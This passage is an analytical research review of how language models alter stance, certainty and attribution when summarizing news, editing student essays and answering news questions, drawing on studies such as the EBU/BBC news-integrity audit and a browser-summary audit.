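- how closely its sentiment toward the most prominent of these matched the articles

When the input had equal numbers of left, center and right articles, center content made up only 4% to 22% of the summary, depending on the model, rather than an equal third. Right-leaning content usually had the largest share, although some of the smaller Alibaba models leaned left. The order of the articles made no significant difference, unlike the order of speakers in the European Parliament.

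*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that models' summaries shifted toward the political center. Nine models each summarized 1,000 articles under four instructions, one asking for a faithful summary and the others for a left, centrist or right perspective. Gemini 3 Pro then labeled every summary as left, center or right. For the models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the faithful summary's label matched the article's only 41% to 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Gemini labeled most of the mismatched summaries centrist.

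Much of this collapse probably comes from the judge. When Gemini 3 Pro labeled full articles in another part of the study, it agreed with the existing labels only about 47% of the time and also tended to choose "center". Summarizing therefore seems to have lowered agreement by only a few percentage points. The judge did recognize strong slants. When xAI's Grok 4 was asked for left-leaning summaries, the judge labeled 95% of them as left. A slant that the user requests is a separate issue, as when a lawyer asks for a summary favoring one side of a case.

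Huang and colleagues have the reverse problem. They took each article's leaning from ratings of its publisher but used a classifier to determine the summary's leaning. If the classifier rarely assigns the label "center", centrist views would seem to be missing even from a summary that copied the articles word for word.

Both studies report the direction in which summaries shift, but neither separates the models' tendency from the classifier's. Running each classifier on the other study's summaries and on the original articles would show how much of the disagreement comes from the classifiers. Some of it may reflect real differences in the summaries, since the studies used different models and tasks.

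Huang and colleagues' results on tone depend less on political labels. Between 36% and 53% of the sentences in the summaries were neutral, a slightly smaller share than in the articles, whereas the browser summaries and product reviews shifted toward neutrality. A summary that combines several political articles may concentrate on the conflict between the parties, which would make it less neutral without any change of wording. The measure of sentiment toward prominent people and organizations records only the size of a shift, not whether coverage became kinder or harsher.

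### A rubric that prefers "argued" and "stated"

Huang and colleagues also tried to make the summaries fairer by having the largest model in each family choose among summaries by that family's models. The judge's instructions recommended "neutral verbs", such as "argued", "stated", "proposed" and "expressed concern". None of the five measures covered verb choice, so the study doesn't show whether the chosen summaries used more neutral verbs. Selection made the Meta models represent the different leanings more equally, worsened most scores for Google's models and barely affected Alibaba's.

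The linguists' verb classes support treating "stated" as neutral, since *Attribute* lists it as plain attribution. They give less support to "argued", which Hunston includes among the verbs with an implicit evaluation. "Argued" normally implies that the speaker gave reasons, so it would make a politician who only repeated a slogan sound more reasoned. "Expressed concern" is also not neutral, because it names a mild worry. It would understate a furious speaker's anger and could overstate the reaction of someone who only asked a question.

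Even the example summary in the instructions uses uneven verbs for opposing speakers. In it, a Democratic senator "argued" that a larger spending plan would create jobs, while a Republican "called it excessive spending". Each verb is fair by itself, but together they suggest that one senator reasoned and the other attached a label. A rubric should therefore check both that each verb is acceptable and that opposing speakers get comparable verbs.

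A preference for neutral verbs also removes more from an angry statement than from a calm one. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, Rudy Giuliani, then a lawyer for Donald Trump, objected when a judge jailed Trump's former campaign chairman, Paul Manafort. "You put a guy in jail if he's trying to kill witnesses," Giuliani told a newspaper, and not for just talking to them. The summary described Giuliani as "stating that Manafort's actions were not severe enough to warrant imprisonment". This keeps his position but makes him sound as if he is giving a legal opinion. Huang and colleagues describe the inflammatory language as "sanitised", yet their measure treats the rise in the share of neutral sentences, from 38% to 44%, as an improvement.

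A judge does have good reason to penalize loaded words. In another example, Giuliani called Joe Biden a "moron", and the summary said that Giuliani "launches inflammatory attack". The insult is an exact quotation, so readers can judge it for themselves, and "inflammatory" adds only the summarizer's opinion. A judge would be right to reject this version.

A list of acceptable words cannot show whose evaluation a word expresses, which is what matters here. If the councillor was shouting, "said angrily" reports something the audience could observe, while "said stubbornly" gives the summarizer's opinion. A judge that has only a list would see both as loaded language, and the instructions name "stubbornly" as an example. A better rule would be to keep any evaluation the source supports, make clear whose it is, and remove the rest.

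The judge's instructions call for both preserved sentiment and a neutral tone, but the two can conflict. In a separate test, one prompt for the summarizing models included both requests. It increased the share of neutral sentences more than any other prompt did, but sentiment toward prominent people and organizations matched the articles hardly any better than before. Sounding neutral was apparently easier for the models than preserving how the articles treated the people in them.

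### Wording that dismisses a view

Developers have their own definitions of slanted wording. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides political bias into five types:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond disagreeing about facts
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue and neglecting others
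- refusing to discuss a political subject without good reason

Several of these correspond to changes of stance in a summary. A model that presents an opinion as its own is using averral where it should use attribution, and one-sided coverage is a form of selection. OpenAI's example of dismissing a viewpoint is putting the user's words in scare quotes. Some of the physicians Beach and colleagues studied similarly put quotation marks around patients' words.

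OpenAI tested its models for bias on about 500 questions covering 100 topics. Bias was mostly mild, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. When bias appeared, the model most often stated a political opinion as its own, gave one-sided coverage or amplified the question's slant. The models rarely dismissed the user. GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested, so it may have favored its own style.

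The definition covers the user's viewpoint but not that of a third person whose words the model reports. Suppose a user who dislikes a politician pastes in one of the politician's speeches and asks for a summary, and the reply introduces every point with "claims" and puts the politician's key terms in scare quotes. The reply doesn't dismiss any of the user's views. A grader might still mark it down for one-sided coverage, but would have little reason to if the summary included all the politician's points. OpenAI's questions wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they are about political subjects and don't include a text to summarize. OpenAI could check for it with the same grader by adding such texts to the test and extending the rule about dismissive wording to anyone whose views the model reports.

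## Whose voice remains: editing experiments and corpus comparisons

Improving a user's own draft resembles reporting because the model is handling another person's claims. It can change how sure that person sounds or give them opinions they never held. Unlike a report, the result appears under the user's name, without a phrase like "she said" to introduce it.

### Essays written with a chatbot

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) first asked 100 Americans to write an essay from scratch on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot running OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. According to the participants' estimates and the chat records, 27 of the 55 had the chatbot write about 40% or more of the text. The other 28 had it write less or none.

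A model judge classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group, which had no chatbot. That increase is relative, so if 30 in 100 control essays had been neutral, about 51 in 100 essays by heavy users would have been. Compared with the control group, heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. Light users gave much the same ratings as the control group.

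The chatbot may not have caused the whole difference. Access to it was randomly assigned, but participants chose how much to use it, and those with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write for them. The questionnaire before the task covered writing and AI, not money, so we can't tell which essays departed from their writers' views. Comparing all 55 participants who had access with the control group would remove the self-selection problem, though the light users would dilute any effect.

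### Edits of finished essays

The second experiment avoids both problems because the writers had already written down their views. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, and the student revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku with five instructions, including one to make general revisions and one to correct grammar.

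The students mostly kept their own style, typically changing the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. When the models made general revisions, pronoun use fell by 40% to 60% and adjective use rose by 57% to 90%. Positive emotion words increased by 37% to 54% and negative ones by 24% to 38%. The emotion counts come from a fixed word list, so they don't show whether the added emotion matched the writer's.

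The researchers used sentence embeddings to estimate how much the meaning had changed. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The distance between the lists for a draft and its revision roughly measures how much changed. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in much the same direction as one another.

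The instructions explain some of this. The instruction labeled "minimal" told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, which encourages extensive changes. The grammar instruction was narrower, but the models also received the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. Without the comments, the shift under the grammar instruction fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for gpt-5-mini, so about two-thirds of it depended on the comments. Someone who pastes in a draft and asks only for corrected grammar should expect much less rewriting than the main results suggest.

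### One passage before and after

A small edit can still do a lot of damage. One student ended a paragraph by doubting that the United States was ready for self-driving cars, and Claude revised it under the grammar instruction:

| | Student's draft | Claude's grammar edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" |
| Judgment | "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" |
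| Voice | "perks", "cons" | "drawbacks", "benefits", "to truly reap their advantages" |

Removing "perhaps" turns a tentative conclusion into a firm one. The edit also reverses the student's judgment that the disadvantages were at least as great as the advantages. The edited sentence no longer makes sense, because it gives this favorable balance as the reason the country is *not* ready.

Claude changed the essay's voice by adding claims as well as by making the vocabulary more formal. It wrote that the tension during the changeover would last until production costs fell, and that the country could be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. The expert's comments may have prompted these additions, but the additions read as the student's own claims, so the student becomes answerable for a forecast they never made.

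Embeddings are poorly suited to catching this kind of error. Swapping two nouns and deleting "perhaps" leaves most of the words in place, so the embedding may hardly move. A new paragraph about hackers would move it much further, even if the student agreed with every word. A shared direction of movement is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect a more formal style as easily as a different opinion. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the edits push the essays toward support for self-driving cars, but they give examples rather than a count of how many essays changed sides. They could get that count by having a judge label each essay's position before and after editing, as they did for the essays on money.

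### What happened to the students' sources

Some of the students cited other people, so the edits contain a little reported speech. Abdulhai and colleagues did not analyze it separately, but they published several essays in full, each with five edits by gpt-5-mini.

In one example, a student who opposed self-driving cars introduced two quotations from the Auto Insurance Center with "according to" and "said". The student's own revision kept both phrases. All five of the model's edits replaced both, using "warns" or "warned", "notes" and "observes", but left the quoted words almost unchanged. "As the Auto Insurance Center notes" commits the writer to the claim, which "said" does not. This student was quoting the site to support an argument and might not have minded, but the same substitution in a neutral report would turn attribution into endorsement.

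In its grammar edit of that essay, gpt-5-mini added hedges to firm statements, whereas Claude had removed a hedge from a tentative one. The student wrote that tests in several states were "proving" that the cars created more danger than the convenience was worth. In the edit, the trials "suggest" that they "may" do so. The student concluded that the cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help", and the edit made this "likely" and limited it to "the near term". Both models might be moving statements toward a moderate level of certainty, but a few published examples are far too little evidence for that.

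The edits also changed who was answerable for a claim. One student stated, without naming a source, that 81% of crashes are due to human error. In two of the five edits, this became something that "studies estimate", although the draft mentions no studies. Another student cited the Centers for Disease Control for the number of road deaths and then wrote in a separate sentence that distracted driving was the main cause. The general edit joined the two, so the agency now appears to vouch for both. (The student may have taken both from the agency, since the draft leaves this unclear.)

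These changes turn averral into attribution, the opposite of what happens when a summarizer deletes "the researcher said that". The model had room to add words here, but it also dropped speakers. Another essay laid out what supporters and opponents of the cars "argue". The general edit by gpt-5-mini presented the supporters' case in the writer's own voice and reduced the opponents' case to a remark that the technology is imperfect.

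### Stance in a model's own prose

Linguists have also compared human writing with collections of text, or corpora, that models wrote from a prompt. Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, counted stance markers in 145 essays by British students and 145 that ChatGPT, running GPT-4, wrote on the same topics, such as fox hunting and the lottery. They checked each case by hand, for example to exclude "may" where it gives permission. The rates per 1,000 words were:

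| Marker | ChatGPT | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 7.46 | 21.25 |
| Boosters | 3.05 | 9.88 |
| Attitude markers, such as expressions of surprise | 1.68 | 3.22 |
| Self-mention, such as "I" and "my" | 0.08 | 3.20 |
| All | 12.26 | 37.55 |

ChatGPT used about a third as many hedges and about a third as many boosters, so its statements were mostly plain. Even without a booster, a plain statement such as "The lottery exploits the poor" can sound certain because it leaves no room for doubt. Jiang and Hyland likewise say the ChatGPT essays contain more unequivocal assertions.

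The size of the gap depends partly on the prompt and the comparison group. The prompt told ChatGPT to act as an expert in academic writing and, for the topic of transport, to write 16 persuasive essays at once. The students used far more stance markers than published researchers do, which Jiang and Hyland suggest may be a sign of inexperience. But ChatGPT used fewer than the researchers too, so there would be a gap with either group.

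Genre also affects the results, so a count from one kind of writing is a weak guide to another. *Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts* (2026) compared 200 journal articles and textbook excerpts in biology and history, half of them written by ChatGPT, on three features of style, including how strongly the author's own stance came through. ChatGPT reproduced the style of journal articles fairly well but did worse with textbooks, and its biology textbook excerpts often read like dense research papers.

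None of this shows what a model does to someone else's words, because an essay written from a prompt has no original to compare it with. A model that rarely hedges in its own essays might still copy every "may" in a text it is asked to paraphrase. It might also hedge less in its own essays because it makes safer claims there. The models that edited the students' drafts removed pronouns the students had written, whereas ChatGPT has no pronouns to remove when it writes an essay without "I".

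Corpora can still suggest which habits to look for when models rewrite text. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons in which model text had fewer expressions of uncertainty or commitment than human text, and more nouns made from verbs, such as "operation" from "operate". If a model also favors such nouns when it summarizes, it will turn more clauses into noun phrases like "the drug's effect on memory", which presuppose what the speaker only suggested.

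### Fewer hedges in research abstracts

If researchers use models to polish their abstracts, and the models tend to drop hedges, published abstracts should contain fewer of them. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, collected 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025 and compared those submitted before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The frequency of ten common hedges, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Abstracts averaged 177 words, so this is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. The frequency of seven assertive words, such as "demonstrate" and "outperform", barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25 per 1,000 words.

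The use of hedges also fell within the two conferences that have papers from both periods, by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, so new conferences in the collection don't fully explain the drop. Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research norms would also have made assertive words more common, and that a drop in hedges alone suggests language models are the cause. This evidence is suggestive at best, because norms could change in a way that reduces only hedges, and the field's topics changed a great deal over the same years.

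The size of the drop also gives reason to doubt that models are the only cause. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that by September 2024 models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts. Even if models had deleted every hedge from that share of abstracts, average hedging would have fallen by about 22.5%, slightly less than the observed drop. Either models had modified a larger share of the abstracts studied, or something else contributed, perhaps researchers picking up the style from reading it. Comparing drafts with their polished versions would settle the matter, but conferences publish only the final text.

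### How models write about other people's work

No published study appears to count the reporting verbs in model output, so we don't know whether models use "showed" or "claimed" more often than human writers do. The closest evidence is about citations. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models fill the gaps. Each model received the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading and some details of the paper, and had to choose real works to cite and write a new sentence about them.

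A model judge then labeled each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or just mentioning it. The human authors' citations were 21% supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% mentioning. The models wrote fewer contrasting citations, between 10.7% and 17.2%, and five of the six wrote more supporting ones. When the human sentence contrasted with the cited work, the model's supported it in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. The reverse happened in only 3.6% to 7.6%.

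The models never saw the sentences they were replacing and usually cited different works, so this does not test faithful reporting. Only 34.6% to 50.6% of the contrasting sentences kept that label, but much of the loss could be because the models had to guess. Guessing would not explain why supporting citations became more common. A model with no information would do best to choose "mentioning", the most common type, and that would have made supporting citations rarer too.

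Abdulhai and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction in peer reviews. They compared two reviews of each of about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 AI conference, one by a person and one that a detection program had classified as AI-written. The average score was 4.43 in the AI-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 10. The AI-written reviews were also less likely to comment on how clearly a paper was written and more likely to discuss whether others could reproduce it.

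If models also report supplied texts generously, they should choose "showed" over "claimed" more often than people do. But in some of the summaries that Zahraei and colleagues studied, the model changed "confirmed" to "claims" when it rejected the source's statement, so the preference may depend heavily on the claim being reported.

### Free indirect speech

There is even less evidence about free indirect speech, which keeps the speaker's wording but drops the quotation marks and "she said". No published study appears to have tested whether models recognize it or use it in summaries.

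*Says Who?* (2024) reports a related test in which models labeled whose perspective short excerpts of fiction take. They did about as well as trained human annotators. GPT-4o reached an average F1 score of 84.79%, where 100% would mean that it found every case of each type and mislabeled none. But a passage can take a character's perspective without using the character's words. "She saw that the letter was gone" is in the narrator's words, while "The letter was gone, damn it!" borrows the character's. A model could correctly label both as her point of view without distinguishing her words from the narrator's.

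We therefore do not know whether a model summarizing a novel or a magazine profile would attribute such a judgment to the character or the author, or state it as fact. The passage that led to Mathieu Lindon's conviction would be a hard case, because a summary could attribute the insult to the crowd or to Lindon. To test this directly, researchers could have models summarize such passages, then ask readers of the summaries and readers of the originals whose opinion the text conveys.

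### Crediting the right speaker

Researchers have tested much more thoroughly whether models can match a quotation to its speaker, and models do well when they have the text. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 identify who was speaking in 28 novels, and it beat earlier published results by a wide margin. Having memorized the books did not explain the improvement. In *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) reached 94.5% accuracy on more than 35,000 quotations from 22 novels, using a smaller, specialized program that runs over 1,000 times faster than methods based on large language models.

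Models are bad at identifying who wrote a quotation when they don't have the text it came from. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models thousands of isolated quotations and asked who wrote them. On a set of quotations by Black and white authors, even the best models named the right person only about a quarter of the time. This mostly tests memory, and a model that summarizes a document doesn't need to remember who wrote it.

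A second part of the study is more relevant because it tested whether models mention an author without being asked. The prompt asked for a one-sentence summary of the context in which a quotation was written. On the same set, the models named no author in 26% to 82% of answers, depending on the model and the group of authors. They failed much less often when the prompt also supplied the author's name, alongside four other quotations and their authors. GPT-5.1 then failed to name the right author about 4% of the time, but three of the other models still failed 15% to 26% of the time.

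When the prompt didn't include the author's name, models left out white men an average of 10 percentage points less often than white women and Black men, and 15 points less often than Black women. The researchers had matched the groups for fame, using the number of search results for each name. When the prompt included the name, the average gap between white men and Black women shrank to about 4 points. Berman and colleagues don't claim that every answer should have named the author, and a one-sentence limit leaves little room to do so, but the limit would not explain why models left out some groups more often than others.

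All these tests use exact quotations, but they don't check whether a model reproduces the words accurately, which chatbots have sometimes failed to do in answers about the news. The tests also don't cover paraphrase, as in meeting minutes, where a model has to reword what several people said and attribute each opinion to the right person. A model could match every line of dialogue in a novel to its speaker and still attribute one colleague's objection to another in the minutes.

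## Audits of assistants and browsers in public use

In an experiment, the researcher chooses the source text and the prompt. A commercial assistant often finds its own sources and combines several in one answer, so it can misreport people in ways that a paraphrasing test would miss. Many people now read such answers. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) takes that figure from a survey by Ofcom, the UK's media regulator.

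Two large audits have examined chatbots and web browsers in public use. In one, journalists rated chatbots' answers to questions about the news and found opinions that the sources had not expressed. In the other, researchers compared news articles with browsers' summaries of them and found that the summaries mostly toned opinions down.

### Journalists rate four assistants

The first audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible. The assistants answered in May and June 2025, and 271 journalists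 rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them.

The journalists found at least one significant problem, roughly one that could mislead a reader, in 45% of the answers. The most common kind was sourcing, such as a link that did not support the claim. Three other ratings concern stance. The shares of answers with significant problems, in percent, were:

| Assistant | Opinion presented as fact | Editorialization | Inaccurate quotations |
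|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| Copilot | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini | 6 | 11 | 20 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| All four | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| All four, with minor problems included | 24 | 20 | 40 |

The editorialization figures cover only the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's own content, and 141 of those answers had a significant problem. The quotation figures cover the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly. As with certainty scores, the rates depend heavily on how large a shift has to be to count.

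The journalists did not rate certainty separately, although some of their examples involve it. After an earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's model gave a 35% chance that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini wrote that the agency had estimated the toll "could exceed 10,000". This wording is hedged, but the reader cannot tell whether the agency thought such a toll was likely. The EBU treated this as a case of missing context.

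The raters may also have applied different standards. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers, and the share that presented opinion as fact ranged from 1% to 17%. If the true rate had been the same everywhere, chance alone would have produced a range of roughly 2% to 11%. Either the assistants did worse in some languages or some newsrooms were stricter, and the study can't separate the two because each newsroom rated only its own answers.

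The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they were judging how technology companies treat their journalism. The EBU campaigns for rules on those companies and was still citing the study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The project teams rechecked every significant problem that a journalist reported, which should have removed some false alarms. But they had no human-written answers to the same questions, so the figures don't show whether a hurried reporter would have done better.

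### "Savage" cuts become "drastic" reductions

The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. The BBC article quoted Sharon Graham, head of the Unite union, as saying that members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity described Graham as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation".

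Graham sounds equally certain in both versions, and the sum is the same. The main change is that the evaluation is neutralized. Calling the cut "savage" accuses the employer of cruelty, while "drastic" describes only its size. The demand also changes slightly, because "mitigation" could include anything that softens the loss, such as a move to another job, but "compensation" suggests money.

This wording understates Graham's anger, and the quotation marks make it a misquotation rather than a paraphrase. A reader trying to judge how angry the union was would reasonably treat a direct quotation as the best evidence available, and would get the wrong impression.

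Other altered quotations changed the claim itself. The European Parliament had said of Türkiye that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity changed this to "remain unmet", which turned a statement of principle into a judgment on Türkiye.

Some altered quotations may have originated in news reports. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". Trudeau's words were "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had already reported that he had called the trade war "stupid". ChatGPT probably picked up their shortened version and put "trade war" inside the quotation marks too.

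NPR, the American public broadcaster, noticed that one of Perplexity's answers did not use quotation marks to separate a source's exact words from paraphrase, so readers could not tell whose wording they were reading.

In an earlier BBC study, 13% of the quotations that assistants attributed to BBC articles were either altered or missing from the article, according to iMEdD Lab, a journalism site. Comparing this figure with the later 12% doesn't show whether the assistants had improved, because the 13% is a share of quotations and the 12% is a share of answers, each of which can contain several quotations.

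### A politician's praise for NATO becomes a fact

Czech Radio asked Copilot what NATO does. Copilot replied, in part, that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The source was an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra, but Copilot did not attribute the statement to him.

This turns attribution into averral. Vondra may have been just as sure as the sentence sounds, so comparing their certainty might show no shift. But "best" is a judgment, and readers would weigh it differently if they knew it came from a politician. Copilot added that membership "is considered an effective defense", which suggests that somebody holds this view but doesn't identify them.

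A link to the interview shows where Copilot found the claim but not who made it, so a reader who sees the broadcaster's address may assume that its journalists are vouching for the claim. The Dutch broadcaster NOS raised this concern after assistants presented statements by politicians and climate experts as facts that NOS had reported.

Leaving out who made a claim does more harm when the claim is disputed. When Radio-Canada asked Copilot how Donald Trump had calculated the tariffs of 2025, it answered that they were equivalent to those of America's trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, which several economists had rejected, and attributing it to the White House would have been enough to warn the reader.

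### A broadcaster becomes a critic of Orbán

Gemini named the wrong speaker in its answer to the Swedish broadcaster SVT about Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister. The answer says that "critics, including SVT and other news sources", argue that Orbán's reforms have undermined democratic institutions. SVT had reported criticism of Orbán but had not made any itself.

Gemini should have said that SVT reported critics' objections. In the terms of Martin and White's appraisal theory, SVT "acknowledged" the critics' view, meaning that it reported the view without taking a side. Gemini instead presented that view as the broadcaster's own opinion. A program that checked only for attribution would have passed Gemini's sentence, since it has a named source and an ordinary reporting verb.

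Several other answers show the same kind of merging. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of climate change and wildfires, although the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini presented a financial economist's praise of the chipmaker Nvidia as the view of the Belgian broadcaster VRT. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk and treated this as a denial, concluding that, "according to" the site, Musk had not made one.

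The audit's prompts requested the broadcaster's material by name, which probably made such errors more common. The EBU suspects that this led Gemini to mention the broadcaster even when it hadn't used the broadcaster's content. Journalists noted unverifiable or incorrect claims about sources in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. Most people who ask about Orbán don't name a broadcaster, so the audit may overstate how often they would see a broadcaster described as a critic. It may also overstate Gemini's rate of editorialization, which includes opinions that Gemini loosely credited to a broadcaster.

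Some of the editorializing more clearly came from the assistants themselves. ChatGPT cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for the claim that Trump had used "simplistic, even flawed, methods" to set tariffs, but RTBF had used neither adjective. Perplexity wrote that Trump's formula was "politically motivated", but that description was in neither of the two articles it cited. Both judgments may be defensible, but readers would mistake them for the broadcasters' judgments.

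### Signs of improvement

The BBC is the only broadcaster with data from two rounds. The share of answers with significant problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% of 362 in December 2024 to 3% of 237 about six months later. Editorialization also became less common, and the evaluators had the impression that fewer answers ended with an opinionated conclusion.

The drop from about 43 answers to 7 is too large to be luck, but changes in the test could have contributed to it as well as better models. The questions were different, and the BBC had to choose the second set further in advance, so it probably included fewer fast-moving stories. The methods also changed slightly. But the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which should have made improvement harder to find.

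All these answers are about 18 months old, and the companies have since replaced the models, so the rates are a poor guide to today's assistants. The examples are still useful as a list of errors to test for. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the EBU and its members were looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, which would show whether the improvement has continued.

### What browsers do to a single article

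The second audit, by Xia and colleagues, is more recent and tests a simpler task, summarizing the web page a reader has open. In February and March 2026, a program opened political news articles from 15 American outlets (five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning) in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser Comet, and asked each browser for a summary. The researchers kept the 13,777 articles that all three browsers had summarized, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

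GPT-5.2 then labeled the slant of every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. On average, 30.8% of the slanted articles received a summary with less slant. Of the neutral articles, 94.7% kept a neutral summary, so about 5.3% seem to have gained a slant in one direction or the other. The reported figure is 2.6%, which seems to be an average of the leftward and rightward shifts. The browsers toned down anger more often than slant, doing so in more than half of the angry articles.

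These percentages hide large differences between browsers. They also come from groups of different sizes, since there were many more neutral articles than slanted ones. The totals make the net effect clearer. The judge labeled these shares of the texts as left, neutral or right, in percent:

| Texts | Left | Neutral | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 21.2 | 60.8 | 18.0 |
| Edge summaries | 15.8 | 74.8 | 9.4 |
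| Chrome summaries | 16.7 | 67.9 | 15.5 |
| Comet summaries | 19.4 | 62.7 | 17.9 |

Edge made the news much more neutral overall and Comet barely did. Comet removed or weakened the slant of some right-leaning articles, but it added a rightward slant to nearly as many others.

The totals are also less sensitive to the judge's mistakes, which should roughly cancel out. The judge agreed with a human annotator on the slant of about 80 of 100 texts, so some of the changes it found will be false. The totals give strong evidence that all three browsers reduced anger. The share of texts without anger rose from 40.5% for the articles to 59.4% for Comet, 66.7% for Chrome and 79.8% for Edge.

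### When attribution looks like neutrality

A lower slant score doesn't always mean that a summary removed an opinion. Xia and colleagues told the judge to classify the author's own perspective and to ignore views that the author only quotes, paraphrases or describes. This rule makes sense for a news article, which may quote an extremist without sharing the extremist's views. But under the same rule, a summary that repeats an article's opinion and attributes it to the article's author can score lower than the article itself.

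Suppose a columnist writes, "Blaming the president for inflation is dishonest." This is averral, and the judge should label it slanted. A browser might summarize it as "The columnist argues that blaming the president for inflation is dishonest." The summary keeps the opinion and attributes it to the columnist. Because the sentence now describes someone else's view, a judge that follows its instructions should label it neutral, and the audit would count a faithful report as a reduction in bias.

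Xia and colleagues noticed a similar effect in their measures of writing quality. They left out sourcing because summaries score well on it automatically, by attributing claims to the article. They do not discuss whether attribution also lowers the slant scores. Such an effect could matter a good deal for opinion pieces. A separate classifier labeled about 7% of the articles as mainly personal opinions or anecdotes.

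In the audit, the judge was not told to ignore reported views when it scored stance toward each party, and those scores also showed less partisanship in the summaries than in the articles. Attribution therefore can't explain the whole reduction in political bias. People could check this directly by comparing each article with its summary and noting whether an opinion had been removed or only attributed to someone.

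### Are the browsers harder on Republicans?

The browsers did not treat the two parties alike. They gave neutral summaries to these shares of partisan articles, in percent:

| Stance of the article | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable to Republicans | 53 | 40 | 31 | 41.2 |
| Hostile to Republicans | 24 | 24 | 20 | 22.6 |
| Favorable to Democrats | 37 | 38 | 30 | 34.9 |
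| Hostile to Democrats | 37 | 33 | 30 | 33.3 |

Praise of Republicans was thus almost twice as likely to disappear as criticism of them. Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and their summaries, and suggest that the articles themselves are the main reason. First, writers often praise through framing and selective emphasis, which a summary easily loses, but express hostility through specific criticisms, which are part of the content. Second, articles hostile to Republicans tend to be only about that criticism, while criticism of Democrats is often a side issue in an article that praises Republicans.

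The browsers neutralized favorable and hostile articles about Democrats at nearly the same rate. If praise were simply easier to lose than criticism, the same gap should have appeared for them. The second explanation could account for the similar rates if hostility toward Democrats was easy to lose because it was so often secondary.

The audit's figures allow a rough test of that idea. Of the articles hostile to Democrats, 27% also favored Republicans, while 14% of those hostile to Republicans also favored Democrats. Assume that the browsers treat the parties equally, and neutralize the hostility in a share *m* of such mixed articles and a share *b* of the rest. The averages in the table then require

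0.27*m* + 0.73*b* = 33.3%

0.14*m* + 0.86*b* = 22.6%

The solution is *m* ≈ 93% and *b* ≈ 11%, which means the browsers would have had to neutralize the hostility in nearly every mixed article but in only one in nine of the others. That is hard to believe, so mixed articles probably explain only part of the gap. The labels are crude, though, because an article can treat Democrats as a side issue without praising Republicans enough to get the second label.

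Comparing browsers is a stronger test because all three summarized the same articles. Edge neutralized 53% of the articles that favored Republicans and Comet neutralized 31%, but the two were only four points apart on articles hostile to Republicans. The articles cannot explain why the gap was so much larger for one group, so some of the asymmetry must come from Edge.

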